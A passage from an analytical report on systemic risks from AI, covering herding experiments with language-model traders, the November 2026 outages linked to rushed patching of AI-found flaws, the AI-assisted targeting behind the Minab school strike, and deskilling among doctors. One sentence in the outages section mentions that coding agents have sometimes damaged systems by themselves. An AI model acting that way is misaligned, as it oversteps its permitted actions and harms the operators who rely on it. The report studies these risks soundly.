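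No authority has yet traced a market crisis to AI. The Bank's November report attributes some recent volatility to investors' changing expectations of what AI companies will earn, but that risk comes from investing in AI and would exist even if no bank used it. The same report says that hedge funds with similar strategies and a lot of borrowed money probably helped to push up French government borrowing costs, which suggests that firms can crowd into the same trades without AI.

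The absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring. The most worrying uses are still rare, so there have been few chances for them to go wrong. Such a crisis might also be hard to recognise. Investigators took nearly five months to explain the flash crash, even though the program at the centre of it followed a rule that anyone could read.

### Herding, liquidity and circuit breakers

The best direct evidence against the fear that AI traders will herd comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). The two Federal Reserve economists repeated a well-known laboratory experiment with language models in place of the human traders. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see earlier trades. A trader herds when it ignores its hint and follows the other traders.

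In one version, as Lee (2026) explains, traders know there is a 95% chance that an earlier trade came from an informed person, while the dealer who sets the price puts the chance at only 14%. The price therefore moves too little after each trade, and following the crowd can be rational. The 32 simulated traders, each giving the average response of four language models, herded less than people did.

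This is useful evidence that language models don't simply reproduce human panic. However, herding, in which traders copy one another, differs from monoculture, in which traders using the same model may act alike because they read the same news in the same way. The experiment gave traders separate hints, so it was not designed to detect monoculture. AI could reduce copying and increase shared error at the same time.

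*Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, may be able to test both. It has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. According to Breeden, it is meant to identify which features of an agent's design produce herding.

AI might also make markets calmer and easier to trade in. The Bank of England's 2025 assessment suggests that AI could bring new information into prices faster and help firms with large debts avoid forced sales. It also cites an argument from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, that more personalised investment portfolios could make investors' holdings less alike. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements of liquidity.

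Automated traders seem able to provide cheap and plentiful liquidity nearly all the time and still withdraw it when sellers need it most. The E-mini's record in 2010 is some evidence of this. CME Group testified that for most of the hour around the crash, the gap between buying and selling prices stayed at its minimum of 0.25 points, even during heavy selling. In the worst half-second, the gap was 26 times as wide.

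The case for circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a sharp move, is stronger. The five-second pause in 2010 interrupted the rapid resale long enough for real buyers to return, and it worked without anyone having to understand what was going wrong. The timing and size of the rebound make coincidence unlikely, though one success is not proof. Breeden said the Bank's simulations could explore similar limits or "kill switches" that would restrict or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A wider halt would address a weakness of the 2010 pause, which covered the futures but not the shares linked to them.

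A pause only helps, though, if somebody is willing to buy when it ends. In 2010 the price had fallen far below what most investors thought the index was worth, so they had reason to return. If most firms rely on models with the same error, they may still want to sell after the pause, whether it lasts five seconds or five hours. A trading halt also can't help banks that have spent years approving bad loans because their credit models shared a mistake.

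## The outages of November 2026 and the rush to fix flaws found by AI

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures interrupted Microsoft's email service, grounded flights across the United States, delayed bank payments and took down a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. One popular explanation for all these failures was that AI had found huge numbers of flaws in old software, and that staff had broken their systems in the rush to fix them.

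This explanation may well be right for some of the outages, but it does not fit the two best documented ones. The table therefore has separate grades for the evidence of each outage's cause and the evidence of a link to flaws found by AI. "Strong" means the operator has published a detailed technical account. "Moderate" means named officials or companies have explained the outage but disagree or give few details. "Weak" means the claim depends on unnamed sources or general remarks.

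| Outage | Reported cause | Evidence for the cause | Evidence of a link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Dormant software defect, extra traffic and missing servers | Strong | None |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | Router installation that flooded the network | Moderate | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Moderate | Weak |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Unexplained internal fault | None | None |
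| NSA, 17 November | Fault during maintenance | Moderate | Weak |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Moderate | None |

### Microsoft 365

Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises the final report Microsoft released on 20 November. Most users could not open their mailboxes in Exchange Online, the company's email service.

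*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the outage to a July update of Microsoft's gateway servers, which pass traffic between customers and its services, based on the company's preliminary report. The update had a defect that made tasks inside Windows compete for the same lock, a mechanism that lets only one task use a resource at a time. Under heavy load, this competition used up a server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding. The problem is worse on machines with many processor cores. Microsoft missed the defect because it had mostly tested the update on weaker machines with fewer cores, and the update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

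In November, Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, switched its traffic to the gateway that also carried Exchange Online, while an unrelated problem from the day before had put nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity out of service. That loss alone raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which had the same defect. If another 20 of every 100 servers fail, each of the remaining 66 has to carry about 52% more than normal, even without the extra traffic from Teams. According to Constantin, the failure was at its worst less than two hours after it began, with over four-fifths of the servers disabled.

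The outage was a common-mode failure, because the servers shared a defect, and also a cascade, because each failure made the next more likely. Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, blamed "three main factors", none of which was AI.

Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they restarted. Companies usually reverse a bad update, but Microsoft's tools could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update. Load tests and three months of normal service had both failed to reveal the defect. Some of the many security fixes that companies installed in 2026 may contain similar defects that cause no trouble until much later.

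### Air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. Its *Nationwide Ground Stop* dates the start of the problem to about 3:30 pm Eastern time on 13 November. The problem spread to 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Officials kept departing flights on the ground until 8:15 pm. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

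The FAA's early findings pointed to equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Amarillo, Texas. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised the network's ageing equipment. The network recovered after L3Harris, the contractor responsible for it, blocked both sites.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a fuller account to a House subcommittee on 1 December, as reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install new communications equipment in El Dorado. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was making the connection unstable, and forced the change through. According to Bedford, this started "a cascading event on a backup copper line" that flooded the network with signals.

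L3Harris (2026) instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the router maker Juniper, replied that its device worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. HPE also said it was not the manufacturer that L3Harris had asked for a software change.

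These accounts differ on what was to blame, but they could all be true. Two routers can each follow their settings and still be incompatible, and a technician can expose the incompatibility by forcing a change over a faulty line. If all the accounts are true, this was an emergent failure much like those Perrow described, including a backup that helped spread the trouble. AI has no part in any of the accounts.

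Each party also has an interest in its own version. L3Harris would rather blame the equipment than its technician, and HPE would rather blame the installer. The FAA has a reason to emphasise the age of its systems, because the administration is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, up from $30 billion a few days before the outage. In its published account, dated 15 November, the FAA said the root cause was still under investigation. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, was due to testify before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December.

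### Banks and the NSA

On 16 November, customers of several large US banks had trouble with their online accounts and with payments through Zelle, a money transfer service. A JPMorgan Chase spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said it was "not cyber-related", according to Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*. The spokesman said other banks' transactions were slow only when they involved JPMorgan. On 17 November, an internal NSA network for classified information went offline. The NSA said only that it had experienced "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

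*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed people. They said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI caused the week's outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed fixes (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI security patching for recent banking glitches, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

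These sources may not be independent. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so his staff and the newspaper's sources may have heard the same briefing. Moynihan spoke on the record and knows how a large bank works, but he was talking about banking glitches in general. What happened at his own bank is also unclear. Forlini lists it among the banks that had outages that week, while Bussewitz and Sweet reported that its services were working on 16 November. Bank executives also have some reason to prefer this explanation, since it blames outages on diligent security work rather than carelessness.

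Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the Washington Sun report's main claim misleading, on the grounds that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. The FAA's explanation does contradict the claim, but the statements from JPMorgan and the NSA are too vague to do so. A security fix can introduce a software bug, and installing fixes is an ordinary part of maintenance. "Not cyber-related" seems to rule out an attack, but not necessarily a fix meant to prevent one. The NSA's use of the word "scheduled" is some evidence against an emergency fix.

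Senior officials said that the outages were unrelated, but also that security fixes were causing disruption. According to Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the failures were "different in their causation", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that "many people are patching their systems". Both points can be true, because two banks that rush their repairs can each break their own systems in the same week.

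### Why waiting and hurrying are both dangerous

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system or disrupt it, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. AI has made vulnerabilities much cheaper and faster to find. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys of more than 1,200 Microsoft fixes in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. The increase looks bigger in November mostly because the earlier figure was so low, at roughly 60.

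AI finds flaws faster than staff can test the fixes. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank hired about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help about 3,000 of its own technical staff fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models. Few organisations could assign about 4,000 people to this work.

Even a patch that correctly fixes a flaw can cause an outage if another program depended on the old behaviour. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the company A Security, told Reuters that organisations install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing. These patches can alter the kernel, the core of an operating system, or network components on which many other programs rely.

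Waiting is dangerous because attackers have similar AI tools. They can also study a published fix to find the flaw it removes, then attack organisations that have not installed it.

Faster attackers can change whether a patch should be fully tested before it is installed. Suppose, for illustration, that full testing takes ten days and reduces the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose also that each day of delay brings a 0.1% chance of a break-in, and that a break-in and an outage do equal damage. Full testing is then the better choice, because it lowers the risk of an outage by 1.5 percentage points and adds only about 1 point of break-in risk. If faster attackers raised the daily chance of a break-in above about 0.15%, installing the patch without full testing would be better.

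- Testing lowers the risk of an outage by 1.5 percentage points and raises the risk of a break-in by about one point, so the company should test first.
- If AI makes attackers three times as likely to strike on any given day, the same delay adds about three points of risk, so the company should install the patch immediately.

In the second case, its patches cause outages four times as often, even though its choice was sensible. A break-in is often worse than an outage, which strengthens the case for hurrying.

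Companies do not have to hurry with every patch, though. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that there had been 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. If companies could identify the dangerous flaws in advance, they could patch those quickly and test the other fixes properly. But exploitation becomes known only after it has happened, and the figure may be low partly because many organisations patched in time. AI might also help sort the flaws, but a dangerous one misjudged as minor would stay open for longer.

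The rush to patch is an example of transformative risk, because AI changes the pace of work for people who may not use it themselves. It also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective, because the AI that finds a flaw may work perfectly, and replacing one careless engineer would not remove the pressure on everyone else.

### How more patches cause more outages

The number of outages can rise even if staff are as careful as before. Let *p* be the chance that one patch causes an outage, and let *n* be the number of patches an organisation installs in a month. It should expect *np* outages a month on average. If the patches fail independently, the chance of at least one outage is

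1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses Microsoft's October figures for *n* and invented values for *p*.

| Patches a month | Chance that each causes an outage | Average outages a month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 500 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 1 in 8,200 | 0.17 | 16% |

If the organisation handles eight times as many patches with the same failure rate, it goes from one outage about every six months to one about every three weeks. If it also shortens its tests and the failure rate doubles, it has one about every 11 days. To keep outages as rare as they were, it must cut the failure rate to about an eighth of its original level.

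The example exaggerates the problem for a typical Microsoft customer, because Microsoft combines many fixes into each monthly update and most companies do not run all the software that the fixes cover. But if one fix breaks something, a company may have to remove the whole update and reopen flaws that the other fixes had closed.

### A failure of implementation or a cost of repair

People who accept that patches caused some of the outages disagree about whether those outages were avoidable. Amit Shah, the chief executive of InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the problem was "a failure of implementation". Shah argued that an AI tool may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the repair will break. The person who approves the patch then "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". In the Amazon cases, too, human review gave little protection unless the reviewer had the time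 and information to question a proposed change.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agreed that staff do not always have time to test every update, but called this a necessary phase. He expects discoveries of flaws to peak and then decline as companies repair their old software. He compared the work to road maintenance, where closing a cracked bridge is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse.

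The bridge comparison is fair about the need for repairs, but less so about how they cause disruption. A highway department can announce a closure, choose a quiet time and set up a diversion, whereas a bank's customers get no warning when a patch fails on a Monday. If the bank had announced a short closure or installed the patch on a few machines first, it might have avoided much of the harm. That supports Shah's view that companies could manage the work better.

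Steinhauer's forecast depends on whether companies remove flaws faster than new ones appear. Unchanged code contains a limited number of flaws, so repeated searches with the same tool should find fewer each time. However, a more capable AI model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, and programmers keep adding code, much of it now written by AI. Microsoft's figures fell from about 1,400 in October to just over 1,200 in November, but two months are far too few to show a peak, and the counting method may have differed slightly between them.

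The two views also lead to different predictions. If poor implementation is the main problem, organisations with better testing and recovery should have fewer outages than others with a similar number of patches. If the problem is mostly a temporary backlog, outages should fall everywhere as the number of new flaws falls, even where practices stay the same. Nobody has published the data needed to test these predictions. For now, improving testing and recovery seems safer, because it would help under either view, whereas waiting for the peak to pass helps only if Steinhauer is right.

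To reduce the harm when a test misses a fault, a company can install each patch on a small share of its machines first, keep the old version ready and limit how far a failure can spread. A fault can still go unnoticed during a gradual rollout. Before Microsoft's outage, the July update had already run worldwide for months. Capping how much traffic failed servers could pass to healthy ones might have helped more in that case.

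### Blaming AI

Some commentators attributed all of the week's outages to AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, wrote that the "most likely answer" was a first wave of unintended consequences of AI. Yet further down they listed several causes and noted the government's explanation that replacing copper wires with fibre had caused the air traffic outage. The day before Fortune published Forlini's more careful article, it ran a headline describing bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". Warner rejected that idea, according to Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*. These headlines and columns show how easily people could have come to blame AI for all the outages, although they don't measure public opinion.

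Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "AI caused the outage," which can mean three things: an AI program damaged a system by itself, as coding agents have sometimes done; an attacker used AI; or people damaged their own system while fixing a flaw that AI had found. Officials reported no sign of an attack in November, and nobody has produced evidence that an AI program caused the damage by itself. Only the third meaning has any support, and only for the banks and the NSA.

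Even there, nobody has shown that AI was a necessary cause. To show that, investigators would need to know which change broke the system, whether that change repaired an AI-found flaw, and whether, without AI, people would have found the flaw later or tested the fix for longer. Neither JPMorgan's statement nor the NSA's gave any of this information. Warner's written statement did not identify individual systems or establish a common cause (IANS, *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, 2026).

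The timing of the outages is weak evidence about any one of them. If newsworthy outages happened independently, at an average of one a week, a given week would have five or more about 0.4% of the time, or roughly once in five years. If the average doubled to two a week, that chance would rise to about 5%, or one week in 19. A cluster is some evidence that outages have become more common, but it doesn't show which of them would have happened anyway. News coverage also makes clusters look larger. After flights stop across a country, journalists are more likely to report a failure at Apple's music service.

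Mistaken attribution leads to the wrong remedies. Better supervision of the contractor or a limit on messages over the backup line might have kept the planes flying on 13 November, but slowing the search for software flaws would not have. The FAA had a similar experience in 2023, when an outage stopped flights across the country and prompted fears of a cyberattack. The agency later found that contract workers had deleted critical files. The November air traffic outage is still a poor reason to dismiss the concern about patches, since the banks and the NSA had different failures.

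Warner wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. These disclosures would help other organisations protect themselves, but they would not explain an outage unless the operator also disclosed which change failed and how it had tested it. Microsoft's reports include much of this detail, so its outage is the easiest of the six to explain.

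## AI-assisted targeting and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system. A person was supposed to approve each target. People still dispute whether AI contributed to the deaths, partly because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

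### From raw intelligence to a strike

The American software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A target now typically passes through these steps:

1. Maven collects satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other intelligence, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
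2. It suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance.
3. It proposes a unit to carry out the strike, a route of attack and a weapon.
4. Officers and legal advisers review the target, and a commander approves or rejects it.
5. After the strike, Maven reviews damage reports and produces a new list of targets.

A three-star commander usually gives approval, or someone more senior does if the target is sensitive, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs the war as head of US Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

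Maven has also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since late 2024. Claude quickly scans and summarises documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over the limits the company set on military use, and has turned to other suppliers.

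The military mostly uses AI to find targets that move or that nobody knew about. The base at Minab was a fixed site, and Albergotti thinks the target probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have rechecked such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

### The school and its place on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post examined satellite images and found a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils, as Reuters showed in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

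Yet data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as a military target. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command used outdated DIA data to create the strike coordinates. An American analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but the people developing targets did not know this, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

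When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit. According to the legal website Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second strike hit. A teacher who survived said the missiles hit less than a minute apart, which left no time to notice the mistake and stop.

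Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media had earlier given totals of up to 175.

In May, Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) calls this claim a lie. The Associated Press found that the school was within the base's outer compound, but behind a fence. Experts told The Washington Post that this location did not make the school a legitimate target.

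The table marks a claim "official" if a named official or government body made it publicly, and "reported" if it rests on press accounts, often from unnamed people. It marks a claim "disputed" if serious accounts conflict.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days | Official | White House figures from April |
| The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Reported | Press accounts |
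| A human makes the final decision on each target | Official, as a general rule | Cooper's statement; nobody has said publicly who approved the school |
| An American missile hit the school | Reported | Unnamed officials, video and satellite images; President Trump has said he doubts it |
| The school was on an active missile base | Disputed | Cooper's testimony, against satellite images of a separate school |
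| Outdated intelligence led to the strike | Reported | Unnamed officials, in several news reports |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Reported | Three unnamed people |
| Reliance on AI contributed | Disputed | Accounts of an unreleased Pentagon review, against earlier statements by officials |

### Old data, ignored warnings and reliance on AI

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. The news organisations that reported it may share some sources, but satellite images independently confirm that the site had changed. A similar mistake happened before AI targeting. In 1999 the CIA relied on old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting air strike killed three people.

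Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

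Yuan (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, retells more of CNN's reporting. Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly, and analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Some records of lower-priority sites were ten years old when the war began. Checking the most dangerous targets first was reasonable, but commanders then approved strikes on sites that nobody had rechecked.

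Staff cuts may have made such mistakes more likely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had shrunk an office for protecting civilians. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that this stopped the office's work on the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military should not strike. But he also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

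The role of AI is harder to judge. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists. But according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg described in September an unreleased Pentagon investigation that listed heavy reliance on AI among the failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds reduced staffing for preventing civilian harm to that list. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

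The September account probably deserves more weight than the March statements, because investigators did not submit their report until April. Still, "heavy reliance on AI" could mean that Maven repeated the database's old label, gave the site a higher priority, or let staff process more targets than they could check.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't rule out that the software contributed to the strike,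 because a person can make the final decision and still rely on a wrong recommendation.

The old data and the bypassed warnings were both probably necessary causes under the counterfactual test from the Amazon case. Experts told Albergotti that the military would have removed the site from the target list if the database had recorded the school. If commanders had heeded the warnings, an analyst would probably have checked recent images and seen the playground.

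Maven is a less certain cause, since the site may have been on the target list anyway. But without Maven, the military might not have been able to hit so many sites on the first day. Iranian state media announced the closure of all schools that morning, so if a slower campaign had reached Minab a day later, the missiles would probably have hit an empty school.

### How human approval can become nominal

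Approval is nominal when the person who gives it has no realistic chance of finding a reason to refuse. Speed can remove that chance, since a single reviewer who worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets would have about 86 seconds for each. The table compares that first day with the average day in the White House's figures, when US forces struck about 342 targets.

| Reviewers working in parallel, day and night | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
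|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. The first column may also overstate the haste, because the military had selected many of the first day's targets in advance and could have checked them over several weeks. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small".

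With more staff or a later start, the military could have checked the targets properly. If an analyst needed two hours to compare recent images of a site with public maps, a thousand targets would take 2,000 hours, or five eight-hour shifts for 50 analysts. According to The New York Times, the two main intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands. If two hours is roughly right, the military could have checked the whole list before the war, and the speed of the software did not force anyone to skip the checks.

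Extra analysts do less to help the commander who gives the final approval. A commander who spent ten hours on 1,000 targets would have 36 seconds for each. That is enough time to see that a file is complete, but not to check whether a building is still part of a base, so the commander has to trust the file. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all rely on one database entry, they can all approve the same mistake. Before the Belgrade bombing, military planners similarly assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

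Automation bias can make human approval a weaker check even when reviewers have time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave members of the public in several countries a national security identification task, with advice from AI or from people. Those with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the AI also affected the results.

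The participants were not targeting officers, and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment cannot show how often officers approve bad targets. It does suggest that a short introduction to AI may prepare officers less well than it seems to, because it may give them confidence in the system before they understand its faults. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, quoted by Klare, has warned that approval could become "a mere formality" for this reason.

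### Between accident and misuse

The strike is hard to classify as either an accident or misuse. The United States intended to hit the site with lethal force, but on the reported evidence, nobody who chose the target knew that it included a school, so the killing of these particular victims was not deliberate.

"Accident" therefore seems the better word for the children's deaths. However, commanders reportedly received warnings that their data was old and went ahead to save time, which is close to the negligence that Krueger described. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The distinction matters even less to those who consider the whole war unlawful, such as Iran's ambassador to the UN, who described the American and Israeli use of AI as an instrument of aggression.

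### Whether faster targeting can protect civilians

People also kill civilians by mistake without AI. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

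This is a good argument for building such a check, which would not rely on the military's own records, but a weaker defence of the systems already in use. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old, though, and recognising an object in an image is a different task from noticing that part of a base has become a school.

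As with security patches, the number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. If people choose 100 targets and get 1% of them wrong, there will be one mistaken strike. If AI halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, five will be mistaken.

Faster strikes might still save lives by ending a war sooner, but they had not done so in Iran nine months after the first attacks. Yet by July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

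Lewis thinks checking the results of strikes is more important than settling whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without such checks, a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Cohen reports that, as of early July, commanders had not ordered the final stage of the usual damage assessment for Minab, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the findings from the investigation's interviews, which could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran avoid the same mistake.

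## Lost skills and hard-to-replace suppliers

The officers who approved targets in Iran may have had too little time to check them. Even with plenty of time, people can fail as a fallback because they no longer practise the task that software does for them. An organisation can also lose its fallback by building its work around one supplier's product until nobody knows how to run the service with a different one. Both problems tend to grow when the AI works well, since people get little practice and have little reason to pay for an alternative when the system rarely fails.

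### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how skills fade in automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operators, whose main jobs are then to watch the machine and to take over when it goes wrong.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarms stop working.

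Taking control of an automated plant is hard for an operator who has only watched it for months. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who is out of practice may overshoot too, and then cannot easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or their own mistakes. Knowledge also becomes slower to recall when it is rarely used. An operator who hasn't been running the plant also lacks a feel for its current state. In manual plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency may not leave time for this.

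Yet an emergency calls for more skill than usual, because something is already wrong and the normal actions may not work. Automation can make the hard parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts. Bainbridge also noted a concern that later generations of supervisors at automated plants would lack the skills of the first, who had once run the plants by hand.

This is mostly an argument about how operators work, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how quickly its doctors would lose a skill. That would require measuring doctors' performance with and without the machine.

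### Colonoscopies with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

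Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to help doctors detect adenomas. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. If the software caused the whole drop, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

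The study was observational and did not use random assignment, so differences in patients or season between the two periods may have affected the result. The margin of error is also wide, ranging from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.5 points. The review found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

Researchers have studied the software's benefits much more, with mixed results. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* cites an Italian trial in which AI raised the detection rate from 40% to 54%, mainly because doctors found more small growths. But the paper's own randomised trial found no significant improvement.

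*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a later, larger study of lost skill. In it, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory test but is less well validated than the adenoma rate. Because the measures differ, the percentages from the two countries are not directly comparable.

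| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not measured | 22.4%, while still using AI for other patients |
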